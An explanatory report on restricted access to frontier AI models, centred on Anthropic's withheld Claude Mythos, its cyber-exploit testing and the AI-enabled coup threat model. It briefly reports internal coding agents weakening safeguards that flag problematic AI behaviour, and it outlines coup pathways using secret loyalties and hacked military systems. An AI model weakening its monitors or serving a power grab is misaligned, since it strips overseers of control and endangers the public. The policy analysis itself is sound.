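# Narrowing Access to Frontier AI Models as a Sign of Who Controls Them

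## What access to a frontier model means and why narrowing it might signal control

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build these models, and most people use them by sending requests over the internet to a model running in a data centre. Access means being able to do this, on whatever terms the company or a government sets. Until 2026 the terms were loose, and most people with a bank card could pay to use the strongest model on sale. Since then developers have held back finished models, demanded proof of identity and cut off some customers and countries, and the US government has helped decide who gets new models first.

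The meaning of narrower access is open to dispute. A company may restrict a model that can break into computer networks so that criminals cannot use it. A company or a government may also restrict such a model to keep a power that nobody else has. The two cases look much the same to an outsider, because most people cannot use the model in either.

### How people reach a model, and where access can narrow

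Most people use a model through an app such as ChatGPT or Claude. Programmers more often use an application programming interface (API), which connects their own programs to the model, and they pay by the token, a piece of text a few characters long. Large organisations may buy the same service through a cloud platform such as Amazon Web services, which puts a second company between the model's developer and the user. In all these cases, the model stays on machines that its developer or the developer's partner controls. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone with enough hardware can copy and run them.

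Access to a single model can come with many conditions. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for one of the strongest models on sale in late 2026, lists access for paying subscribers in the app, developers through the API and companies through three cloud platforms. The model costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. A faster mode costs double, and keeping requests on US machines costs 10% more. By default, Anthropic keeps data for 30 days for safety monitoring. Filters divert many questions about biology and cybersecurity to less capable models, and people whose legitimate work suffers can apply to a verification programme.

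A developer can also narrow access earlier and more completely than this, by keeping a model secret or delaying its release. In the most closed case, according to Irene Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), only a select group within the company knows that the model exists. In April 2026, Anthropic judged its Claude Mythos model too dangerous for general sale. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that a public version with safeguards appeared less than three months later. The less restricted version stayed off general sale, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*.

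Providers screen customers by identity and location separately. OpenAI tells customers on a help page that proving who they are is only part of eligibility, since some models and features need further approval. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* bars companies more than 50% owned by firms based in places such as China, wherever those companies operate. Customers can also lose access they already have. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* already lists that model, released in June 2026, as a legacy product that the company will retire no sooner than June 2027. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* lists reasons the company bans individual accounts, including repeated breaches of its usage policy and sign-up from an unsupported location.

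Some narrowing is hard to detect. *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, by the computer scientist Andy Konwinski, describes an Anthropic policy that could silently give worse answers to users who seemed to be training competing systems. The company dropped the policy after researchers complained. A customer affected by such a policy would still have an account and get replies, and so would have no reason to report a restriction.

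People can also have less access to a model than its general availability suggests. *Beyond Release* (2025) separates the decision to release a system from what people need in order to use it, which it sorts into resourcing, usability and utility. A laboratory with no budget for tokens is offered a model on the same terms as a bank but can do much less with it. Open weights present a similar problem, because ordinary computers cannot run the largest models.

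### Staged release, structured access and the release gradient

Developers were limiting access to models well before 2026. In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, smallest first, while it and outside partners studied possible harms. At the time, the company was worried about disinformation. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, treats that release as the precedent for what developers do now, and describes 2026 as consolidating an old practice more than breaking with it.

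*Structured Access* (2022), by Toby Shevlane, then at the University of Oxford, provides the theory. It describes a trained model as both information that people can copy and a tool they can use. Publishing the model file lets people do both. Publishing only part of the information is also a problem, because no amount of it lets users do only good things. For example, Microsoft researchers once released a chatbot without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because its outputs were often offensive. Users could either get no text from it or find substitute code elsewhere and use the chatbot in full.

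Shevlane proposes structured access, in which people can use an AI system through controlled interactions without receiving the information behind it. This involves two kinds of limit. Use controls govern who may use the system and for what, either through software design or through procedures such as vetting. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from altering or copying the system to escape the use controls. Both work best when the model runs on the developer's servers, where the developer can monitor use, change the rules and withdraw a capability that turns out to be unsafe. An early example is OpenAI's GPT-3, which approved users could reach only through a web page or an API. Shevlane notes that this arrangement had commercial as well as safety motives.

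Solaiman, who works at the model-sharing company Hugging Face, put these arrangements on a scale with six levels: fully closed, staged release, hosted access through an app, access through a cloud or API, downloadable, and fully open, where the training data and code are also public. Each step towards openness makes outside research and auditing easier but misuse harder to control. Solaiman sees a tension at the centre of every release decision between openness, which spreads power, and closedness, which limits harm. Releases from 2018 to 2022 show that large companies moved towards the closed end after GPT-2, especially with their more powerful models. They also show that models released at the middle levels can leak. Stability AI at first only hosted its image generator Stable Diffusion, but the weights leaked 12 days later.

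Both schemes describe choices that a developer makes about its own product. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose taking that choice away from developers. Their model has three tiers, for learning, exploration and frontier work. Anonymous use would be acceptable in the lowest tier, while the highest would require full identification and logging. A system would be assigned a tier for each of its capability, its autonomy, the field it works in, and its declared use and safety record, and the highest of those tiers would apply. An independent body, such as a national AI safety institute, would define the tiers. Nobody runs frontier access this way at present, but the proposal shows that tiering does not require a company to be the gatekeeper.

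### The argument that exclusive access is a danger

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, makes the fullest case for worrying about narrow access. It examines how a small group might use AI that outperforms human experts to seize power, even in an established democracy.

Seizing power has always taken a lot of people. A would-be dictator needs soldiers who follow orders, officials who keep the state running and specialists who can build or break things, and any of them can refuse, stall or talk to a journalist. AI that does their work removes this check. Davidson and colleagues describe three ways this could happen. Leaders could replace staff with AI systems loyal only to them, someone could build a secret loyalty into systems that others later deploy, or a few people could gain exclusive access to "coup-enabling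 capabilities", meaning superhuman skill in weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and cyber offence. Access is exclusive when a few executives or officials can use these capabilities and nobody else has anything comparable.

From there the argument goes step by step:

1. Only a few organisations can afford to build frontier models, and rising costs or a government decision to centralise the work could reduce their number.
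2. Once AI does AI research better than people do, the leading project may pull far ahead of its rivals.
3. Inside that project, a chief executive or a senior official could reserve the best systems for a small circle, and could give security as the reason.
4. The circle could run enormous numbers of copies at once, a workforce with nobody in it to blow the whistle.
5. It could set them to designing new weapons, or to hacking the autonomous military systems that a state already fields. It would not have to defeat the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions while other forces stayed out of the way.

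Narrowing access matters to this argument because the same announcement could accompany a restriction that a developer imposes for good security reasons or one that begins a seizure of power.

Developers should write and enforce rules against using AI for a coup, audit their systems for secret loyalties, and share frontier systems with several independent stakeholders. Governments should set principles for their own use of advanced AI, oversee frontier projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. Sharing is meant to prevent any small group from having sole access to frontier capabilities, and none of these measures requires releasing everything to everyone.

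Restricted access to a model does not by itself show that a company has exclusive access in Forethought's sense. Two rival companies that each keep an equally strong model private do not, because each can check the other. A company does have exclusive access if it sells a good model to millions but keeps a far better one for its own executives. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos* applies the argument to a real model. It argues that strong hacking ability reduces the number of people a plotter needs, and that restricting access lets one private company decide who may defend themselves. But it also predicts that competitors will catch up soon. If they do, exclusive access will be brief, and the greater danger may come from the many people who have the capability afterwards.

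### The argument that wide release arms attackers

A developer that hosts a model can monitor it, limit its use, patch it and shut it down. Toh and Jain observe that once somebody downloads the weights, the developer loses all of these controls over that copy. Users can also remove the safety training. Toh and Jain cite researchers who did this to the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 for under $200 of computing. Tests on the original model therefore reveal little about the altered copies that people will use. This matters little for less capable models, but if a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software, the developer has to get the decision to release the weights right the first time, because it can't be reversed.

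Restricting access to a frontier model is meant to give defenders time. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) works out when it does. A well-funded attacker who is denied access to a model may steal its weights, train a copy on its outputs, go through a middleman or wait for a foreign rival's release. The volunteers who maintain much of the world's open-source software have fewer options. Commey assumes that each group finds an adequate substitute at a constant rate λ, so its average wait is 1/λ years. He shows that restriction leaves attackers with more time-discounted use of the capability than defenders exactly when the attackers' rate is higher. In the model's baseline, attackers wait about 1.05 years on average and defenders about 1.43.

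Immediate release raises a group's expected capability at time t by q·e^(−λt), where q measures how useful the model is to that group. At the baseline rates, and with q equal across groups, the gain after one year is about 0.50q for defenders and 0.39q for sophisticated attackers, which favours release. But opportunists gain almost all of q because they would hardly ever have found a substitute, and there may be a great many of them.

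A compromise is to give defenders the model first and everybody else later. This works only if defenders finish deploying their fixes before the public release and before attackers find a substitute. If defenders need three months on average, the window lasts three months, and attackers search at Commey's baseline rate, the chance of success is about 57%, which is respectable but far from safe. Doubling the window would help, but every other legitimate user would have to wait longer.

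Commey finds that each of the policies compared, from controlled access to nearly unrestricted open weights, comes out best under some set of assumptions. One assumption bears directly on the Forethought argument. The baseline assigns a one-time loss to open release, because nobody can recall copied weights, but none to controlled access. The model can include losses such as "political capture" of whoever controls access, and the wider runs vary their size, but the baseline sets them to zero. Someone who takes exclusive control seriously would start with a nonzero value and could favor a different policy.

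The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* argues that restricting access to keep out bad actors concentrates power in a few Silicon Valley firms and diverts money from hardening the systems those actors would attack. Konwinski fears a "permissioned frontier" on which scientists can work only with the permission of a few companies. Shevlane answered this kind of objection in 2022. Open release lets each user use a model freely but gives nobody a say in how others use it, and the gains may go mostly to people who are already powerful, just as the police would still make the arrests if every shop sold handcuffs. On this view, sharing the developer's power over access requires governments or independent bodies to set the rules for it.

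*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) recommends exploring a middle course in which many defenders get vetted access. It argues that a fully closed model reduces misuse but leaves defence narrow and dependent on one vendor's private choices. Vetted access comes fairly close to what Davidson and colleagues want, provided the people with access are independent of the company and of each other. It is a weaker safeguard if the developer picks the partners and can drop them at will.

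### Five explanations for a restriction

Developers have reasons besides danger to turn customers away, and Anton Leicht gives several in *Cut Off*, an essay on why frontier access will become scarce. One is distillation, the training of a new model on an existing model's outputs, which lets followers copy in months what was very expensive for the leader to develop. Another is limited computing power. An extra copy of ordinary software costs almost nothing, but each additional user of a frontier model occupies scarce chips. Leicht also expects that once the US government has a role in deciding who gets access, it will use that role for bargaining. *Who Governs the Machine?*, a Hudson Institute report by Tsiporah Fried, goes further and argues that Washington has begun to treat frontier models as strategic assets, much like advanced semiconductors.

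The remaining possibility is exclusive control, in which one actor or a small group can use a capability, deny it to others and answer to no one for that choice. An observer would expect to see different things under each explanation.

| Explanation | What an observer would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Safety | Limits on specific dangerous uses, published test results, vetted defenders let in, and looser terms once safeguards or fixes are ready |
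| Scarce computing power | Quotas, queues and higher prices for every kind of use, easing when new data centres open |
| Commercial advantage | Rivals and resellers cut off even for harmless work, with early access for the biggest customers |
| State policy | Nationality or ownership decides who gets in, officials see models first, and terms shift with diplomacy |
| Exclusive control | The holder goes on using the capability while rivals and overseers have no equivalent, and the limits outlast the reason given for them |

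Real restrictions mix these motives. Anthropic justifies its rule on foreign-owned companies by citing both security and competition with American firms. RUSI notes that giving the US government early access may also win a developer contracts, so one arrangement can serve both state policy and commerce. Even a sincere safety motive does not rule out exclusive control, because control depends on what the holder can do and who can stop it.

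### Six questions to ask of any restriction

Motives are hard to observe and terms are easier. RUSI asks who sets the tiers, on what published criteria, and with what recourse for those on the wrong side of the line. *Glasswing exposed a governance gap* complains that when Anthropic chose who could use Mythos early, it had no agreed criteria to follow and nobody to answer to. With three additions, RUSI's questions can serve for every kind of restriction, whether a company or a government imposes it:

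1. What does the restriction cover? It may take in a whole model, one dangerous skill, a faster service or the weights.
2. Who decides? The answer may be a company, a government, or a company under pressure from a government.
3. What published criteria does the decision follow? A threshold that only officials can read does not count as published.
4. Who is exempt? The developer's own staff nearly always are, and partners, agencies or large customers may be.
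5. How long does it last? A fixed end date differs from a condition such as "when safeguards are ready", and both differ from silence.
6. What appeal exists? An appeal to the company that made the decision is worth less than one to a court or a regulator.

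## Claude Mythos: a model withheld from general sale in 2026

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it said it did not plan to put the model on general sale. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reported that a mistake with the company's website software had already revealed part of the news by exposing a draft post. In the draft, Anthropic warned of models that would exploit software flaws far faster than defenders could respond.

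Anthropic's announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), gives the model's hacking ability as the reason for holding it back. Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, serious flaws that the software's makers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. To use a flaw, an attacker also needs an exploit, a program that uses it to crash a machine or take it over, and Anthropic said Mythos Preview could write those too.

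### What Anthropic tested

The technical evidence comes from *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (2026), by Carlini, Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic. They put a program and its source code on an isolated machine and gave the model a short prompt, in effect a request to find a security flaw. The model read the code for possible flaws, ran the program to test them and reported any it confirmed. Many copies worked at once, each on a different file, starting with the files the model had rated most likely to contain bugs. A final copy filtered out trivial reports.

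The best-known result is a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. A computer receiving data over the internet acknowledges the pieces that have arrived, and OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps. Its code checked the end of each acknowledged range but not the start. An attacker could pick a starting number so far from the real one that the arithmetic overflowed, making two comparisons true that should never both be true. OpenBSD then deleted the only entry in the list, tried to attach a new entry to it, and crashed. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings.

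The team also compared Mythos Preview with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best model on sale at the time. Opus 4.6 turned flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. In another test, the team ran each model once on each of about 7,000 entry points in open-source projects and graded the worst crash it caused on a scale of 1 to 5, where 5 means complete control over what the program does next. Opus 4.6's highest grade was a 3, which it reached once. Mythos Preview reached grade 5 on ten fully patched targets.

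Outsiders could check little of this in April. Software makers had patched fewer than 1% of the flaws, so Anthropic kept the details of the rest secret. For some of them, it published cryptographic hashes, short codes that would let it prove later that it already had the reports. Contractors hired by Anthropic manually reviewed 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them. Anthropic extrapolated from that sample to claim that thousands of the flaws are serious.

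Anthropic later wrote that a main reason for the limited rollout was the model's ability to turn flaws into exploits and combine them into complete attacks (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*). This worried the company more than the model's ability to find bugs. Most attempts to reproduce Anthropic's results tested only bug finding, so they didn't test the skill that worried it most.

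### Who got the model

Anthropic offered Mythos Preview to the members of Project Glasswing, a programme for securing widely used software. The 12 launch partners were Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Anthropic's staff and many of the partners had already been using the model for several weeks.

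On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. Each had to meet the company's security requirements first. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), for most of them a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people. The first partners had by then found over 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, and checking, reporting and fixing them had become the slow part of the work. About 200 organisations then had Mythos, and Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need the most advanced cyber tools.

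In the same post, Anthropic said that general release would need strong safeguards against misuse, which neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had yet built. A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and called its safeguards robust enough. Perhaps the last tests went well that week, or perhaps the earlier post was cautious, but either way Anthropic set the threshold itself.

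### One model in two versions

Fable 5 and its restricted twin, Mythos 5, are the same underlying model with different filters. In Fable, separate AI systems called classifiers look for requests that involve hacking, biology or chemistry, or that seem to be part of a distillation attempt. When a classifier flags a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers it, and the user gets a notice. Anthropic reported that more than 95% of sessions involved no switch to Opus, and that Fable performed practically as well as Mythos in those sessions. This average obscures large differences between users, since a biologist might trigger the filters all day and an accountant never. At launch, most biology and chemistry questions went to Opus. Anthropic has since adjusted the biology filters to catch fewer harmless requests.

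Anthropic defends its distillation filter by arguing that a rival's copy of Fable might come without safeguards. That is plausible, but the filter also protects Anthropic's business.

Anthropic reported several tests of the cyber filters. When it set Fable to refuse flagged requests outright, the model made no progress on hacking tasks, although nobody was trying to get round the filters in those runs. Outside testers in a bug bounty found no universal jailbreak, a single method that broadly defeats the safeguards, in over 1,000 hours of searching. The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, made progress towards one in a short trial. Anthropic said that preventing every universal jailbreak was probably impossible, and that it aimed to make them slow and costly enough to catch in time.

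Soon after the launch, a US export order took both models offline, and Anthropic later restored them. Anthropic released the next pair, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, on 1 September, again limiting Mythos to vetted partners (Axios, *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). In October it moved the Glasswing members into a larger verification programme to which any security team can apply. It released the current pair on 9 November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) again describes the two as one model, with Fable open to all users and Mythos open to organisations that apply for cybersecurity or biomedical work.

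The benchmark table on the product page, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, shows where the versions part. These are the four rows that give a Mythos 5.2 score, with Opus 5.5, a cheaper and generally available model, for comparison:

| Test | Fable 5.2 | Mythos 5.2 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific research (Terminal-Bench-Science) | 74.6% | 75.3% | 58.7% |
| Cybersecurity (CyScenarioBench) | no score | 76.3% | 67.6% without safeguards |
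| Cybersecurity (CVE Rediscovery) | no score | 89.6% | 81.3% without safeguards |
| Protein design | no score | 85.1% | 82.6% without safeguards |

The one row with separate scores for Mythos and Fable shows a gap of 0.7 points. In the other three, Anthropic printed only the Mythos result because Fable's safeguards intervene in those tasks. The table therefore shows which kinds of work the public version restricts, but not how badly it does them. For coding, office work and everything else, Anthropic gives a single score for both models.

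The last column shows how quickly ordinary models have caught up. With its safeguards off, Opus 5.5 beats September's Mythos 5.1 on all three restricted tests, including CyScenarioBench, where it scores 67.6% to Mythos's 61.7%. By November, Anthropic was mainly restricting who could turn off the safeguards on models that everyone could use, rather than withholding a separate model.

### What the price shows

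Mythos Preview cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens after a partner had used up its credits. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* lists Opus 4.6 at $5 and $25, a fifth as much. Mythos 5 cost $10 and $50 in June, and Mythos 5.2 costs $8 and $40, 68% less than Mythos Preview cost seven months earlier.

Anthropic charges the same price for Mythos 5.2, the restricted version, as for Fable 5.2, which suggests that it isn't restricting access to Mythos in order to charge more for it.

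The price cut is weaker evidence of why Anthropic withheld the model in April. A high price could reflect high running costs, a shortage of chips, or customers' lack of alternatives, and the price alone doesn't show which. Mythos 5.2 is also newer than Mythos Preview, so better engineering may explain some of the drop. A token price also doesn't measure what a partner gains from having the model while its competitors don't.

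### Could other models do the same?

Withholding Mythos would protect nobody if anyone could get the same results from a model already on sale. Several security companies set out to show that this was possible, starting within days of the announcement.

In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Stanislav Fort showed eight cheaper models, most of them open-weight, code containing flaws that Anthropic had publicised. Fort founded AISLE, which sells its own AI bug finder. Each model got the relevant function and one question, without tools. The first flaw was a 17-year-old bug in the FreeBSD operating system, whose code copied data of a length chosen by the sender into a fixed-size space. All eight models found it, including one that costs $0.11 per million tokens. A flaw in OpenBSD, another operating system, was harder. One model worked out the whole chain and another got part of it, although the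 prompt had told them to consider what happens when the numbers wrap around.

A reader then pointed out that one of the small models still reported a flaw in the code after FreeBSD had fixed it. Fort ran each model three times on the fixed code and published the results. Only one model classified the code as safe in all three runs, and three models raised a false alarm in all three. This is a serious weakness, because somebody has to check each alarm.

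Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* came closer to Anthropic's method. Vidoc, which also sells security tools, ran GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 in an open-source coding agent. The model divided a file into pieces, then a separate agent examined each piece and could look up the rest of the code. Both models found the FreeBSD flaw and a flaw in the cryptography library Botan in all three runs. Opus 4.6 also found the OpenBSD flaw every time, while GPT-5.4 never did. Both had only partial success on the video software FFmpeg and the encryption library wolfSSL. Scanning a file cost less than $30, but Vidoc had picked files it knew contained a flaw.

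A third company, Semgrep, got the opposite result. According to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay by a former penetration tester, Semgrep gave Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and several open models the files with the FreeBSD and OpenBSD bugs and asked them to find vulnerabilities. None found either bug. Vidoc had split the file into pieces, which may explain some of the difference, but the models in Semgrep's test mostly failed even when the researchers pointed them to the right function. Older models could evidently find these bugs, but only with the right system around them.

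AISLE went on to build such a system. Its *System Over Model* reports that the company's scanner found the FreeBSD flaw with very small models and no hints about where to look. In *System Over Model, Tested*, the independent tester clearbluejar ran the scanner on about 50 files with two open-weight models. Both seemed to miss the flaw at first, but a second run put that result in doubt. By August, a researcher had also replicated findings of this kind with commercial models and a purpose-built workflow (APNIC, *Finding zero days with any model*, 2026).

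None of these experiments produced the kind of working exploit that worried Anthropic. Fort came closest by asking the models how they would attack FreeBSD when the attack code needed over 1,000 bytes and the flaw left room for about 304. Mythos Preview had split its code across 15 network requests. None of the cheaper models proposed this. Some suggested other methods that looked plausible, but nobody tested them. Fort acknowledges that building exploits may depend more on frontier models, but argues that defenders seldom need to build them.

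The best evidence on exploits favours Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 cyber benchmarks into one index and put Mythos Preview roughly 7 months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was on general sale, was about 3 months ahead. On ExploitBench, which uses 41 real flaws in the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser, Mythos Preview achieved the most severe outcome on 16 to 18 flaws and GPT-5.5 on one or two.

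Some readers had got a different impression in May, when the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) reported in *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* that the UK AI Security Institute had found the two models comparable. Epoch AI traces much of the confusion to an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5. Glasswing partners got a later, much stronger version.

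Epoch AI is less sure about bug finding. Serious flaws recorded by 21 large organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had just handed out credits worth up to $100 million, and earlier models might have found many of the same bugs if somebody had spent as much running them. Opus 4.6 had already found over 500 vulnerabilities in open-source software, according to IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*.

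Individual projects have had very different results with Mythos. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April and credited Mythos with finding 271 of them. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the file-transfer tool curl, got one minor flaw and four false alarms from a Mythos scan and called the model "an amazingly successful marketing stunt". Other AI tools had already checked curl's code, so there was less left to find. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* reports a later test on one common kind of flaw, which lets users reach other people's records. Mythos was right in 80% of its reports but found only 13.9% of the flaws. Claude Opus 5, a newer public model, was right slightly less often but found 38.2%.

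The stated reason for withholding Mythos Preview holds up for exploits, where the model was some months ahead of anything on sale, but it is weak for bug finding. Defenders outside Glasswing mostly needed to find and fix bugs and could do much of that with public models, so the restriction may have affected them less.

### The case against Anthropic's choice

Anthropic may have withheld Mythos from general sale because it lacked the computers to serve everyone. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* cites a Financial Times report in which several people with knowledge of the matter said the company was waiting until it had enough capacity. The June launch gives this some support. API customers had full access to Fable 5 immediately, but Anthropic included it in subscriptions only until 22 June and said it would return as a standard feature when capacity allowed.

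A shortage of computing power could therefore have contributed to the delay between April and June. It can't explain the remaining restriction on Mythos, since Fable and Mythos are the same model and presumably need the same chips. Anthropic saves little computing power by making penetration testers apply for Mythos while anyone can use Fable to write software.

Critics also object to a company choosing which organisations get a head start. Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products, received the model months before smaller rivals could apply for it. Palo Alto Networks has said that frontier models, including Mythos, did a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks. AISLE and Vidoc compete in the same market without early access, which gives them a reason to argue that Mythos is nothing special. Schneier, who cited AISLE's research when he called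 the model hype, advises the company. The two companies' commercial interest doesn't make their experiments wrong, and Fort published the result that hurt his case.

Anthropic says in its defence that it chose its partners because a very large part of the world relies on their software. This is convincing for Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, but less obviously so for JPMorganChase, which is a bank.

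In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, Schneier objects that decisions about releasing such models should not be left to a single company, and he expects eventual regulation. Anthropic partly conceded this in April, when it wrote that an independent body might be the ideal home for such work in the medium term, but in November it was still vetting applicants itself.

Anthropic's main argument for acting alone was urgency. In June it expected many other developers to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards, and it wanted defenders to repair as much as they could first. But many of the flaws must still have been open when Fable 5 went on sale 63 days after the April announcement, since Anthropic gives software makers up to 135 days after a report before it publishes the details of a flaw. The safety of that release therefore depended far more on Fable's filters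 than on repairs.

OpenAI ended the staged release of GPT-2 in November 2019 by publishing the full version, whose weights anyone could download, and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. Anthropic, by contrast, has kept the weights of both Fable and Mythos to itself. It took nine weeks to offer the public a Mythos-class model, but seven months after the first announcement people still had to apply for access to the hacking and biology skills that the filters block.

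## Models used inside AI companies before or instead of release

An early version of Mythos Preview went into wide use inside Anthropic on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the public announcement, according to the company's *System Card* (2026), the safety report on the model. Outside partners with access could use the model only for cybersecurity, while Anthropic could also use it to help build its next models without customers being able to tell.

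Unlike customers who lose a product, people who don't know a model exists can't complain about lacking access to it. The widest gap in access may therefore also be the one with the least evidence.

### How a private model could extend a lead

In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Stix, Pistillo and colleagues explain how this gap could concentrate power. Nearly all of them worked at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. They argue that AI researchers are an AI company's scarcest and most valuable workers, so a model that does part of their job lets the company try more ideas and finish its next model sooner. That model can do more of the job, so the one after it arrives sooner still. A company that starts slightly ahead always gets the better research assistant first, and its lead grows.

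The same reasoning weakens the case for selling the model. Sales bring in money, but they also let competitors use the model, and at some point the company does better by keeping the model to itself. Stix and colleagues thought that some models might only ever be used inside the companies that made them. They point to Safe Superintelligence, whose only planned product is a safe superintelligence and which would therefore probably not release any earlier model.

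They also suspected that internal versions would have weaker safeguards. A company has less reason to block dangerous requests from employees than from strangers. Agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) may also need access to the company's code, its computing clusters and the weights of the next model. Problems can arise even if nobody intends harm. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that two internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

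Companies have not cut back on releases so far. Anthropic's last three pairs of Fable and Mythos models came out 84 and then 69 days apart. But a company can release models quickly and still keep a better one for internal use. On 6 October OpenAI published mathematical results from an internal model, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Some private tools are harmless. Stix and colleagues cite one that writes software tests, which Meta used only for Instagram and Facebook.

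### How long insiders have had models to themselves

The access lag is the time between a model's first use by a privileged group and its general availability. It should be easy to calculate, but companies always announce the second date and seldom the first. These are some documented cases, with one from before 2026 for comparison:

| Model | Earliest documented use or training | Next public step | Gap |
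|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Available inside OpenAI | General release in March 2023 | 6 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026, inside Anthropic | Announcement on 7 April, for partners only | 42 days |
| Claude Fable 5, the first public model of the Mythos class | 24 February 2026, counting from Mythos Preview | General release on 9 June | 105 days |
| GPT-5.5 | Several weeks before release, by some Nvidia staff | Release on 23 April 2026 | Several weeks or more |
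| GPT-6 Astra | Training experiments from about 20 July 2026 | OpenAI still describing the safeguards for release on 1 September | About 6 weeks or more |

Only the Mythos dates are exact. Mythos Preview never went on general sale, and the report that Anthropic (2026) published with Fable 5 describes Fable 5 as a new model, so the 105 days measure how long the public waited for a model of the same class. The GPT-5.5 entry comes from Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026) and shows that a supplier's staff got the model before ordinary customers. OpenAI's own staff presumably had it even earlier. For Astra, the wait is measured from training, not from when researchers began using the model in their work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains part of the wait. Astra was the first model that the company rated as having critical hacking ability, and that rating triggered stronger safeguards.

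These lags have not grown in the past few years. An Anthropic employee has said that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT. But a company can now do more with a model before releasing it.

### How much research the agents do

OpenAI has published the most detailed figures. Its *Research acceleration* (2026), posted on 6 September, used an AI classifier to sort the tasks that researchers had given to coding agents by how long a person would need for each, and then to judge whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. A follow-up on 18 November, *Research acceleration* (2026), subtitled "The jagged frontier", used an updated method.

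According to EconoTimes, the November post estimates that in October agents completed 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours without human help, up from 23% in March. For tasks lasting four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but 25% at writing the code that runs finished models.

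OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so it is unclear from the figures how much of the rise is due to better models. The percentages also cover only tasks that someone chose to give to an agent, so the 46% is not a share of all research. In the September data, a person had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

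The amount of use is easier to measure. In mid-August, OpenAI's agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked, and The Rundown AI gives a later figure of 5.7 per researcher. The median researcher's daily use in October was worth $2,400 at the prices OpenAI charges customers, four times the August figure. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* finds the same pace. Over 250 working days, $2,400 a day comes to $600,000 per researcher, though OpenAI presumably pays less than list price for its own use. Few universities could pay list price for that much use, even if OpenAI sold them every model on the day it was finished.

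Running time is a poor measure of useful output, though, since an agent can spend all night on a bad idea. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's staff to keep frontier agents for three months. But the question was hypothetical, and it compared having frontier agents with not having them. The value of a private model depends on how much better it is than the best model on sale, and OpenAI's figures don't separate the unreleased model from the one on sale.

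Anthropic has tried to measure how much of its AI research and development Claude leads, meaning that Claude does most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises. The Rundown AI reports that the company's index put this share at 26% in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude supplied some of the ratings itself, which is a reason for caution.

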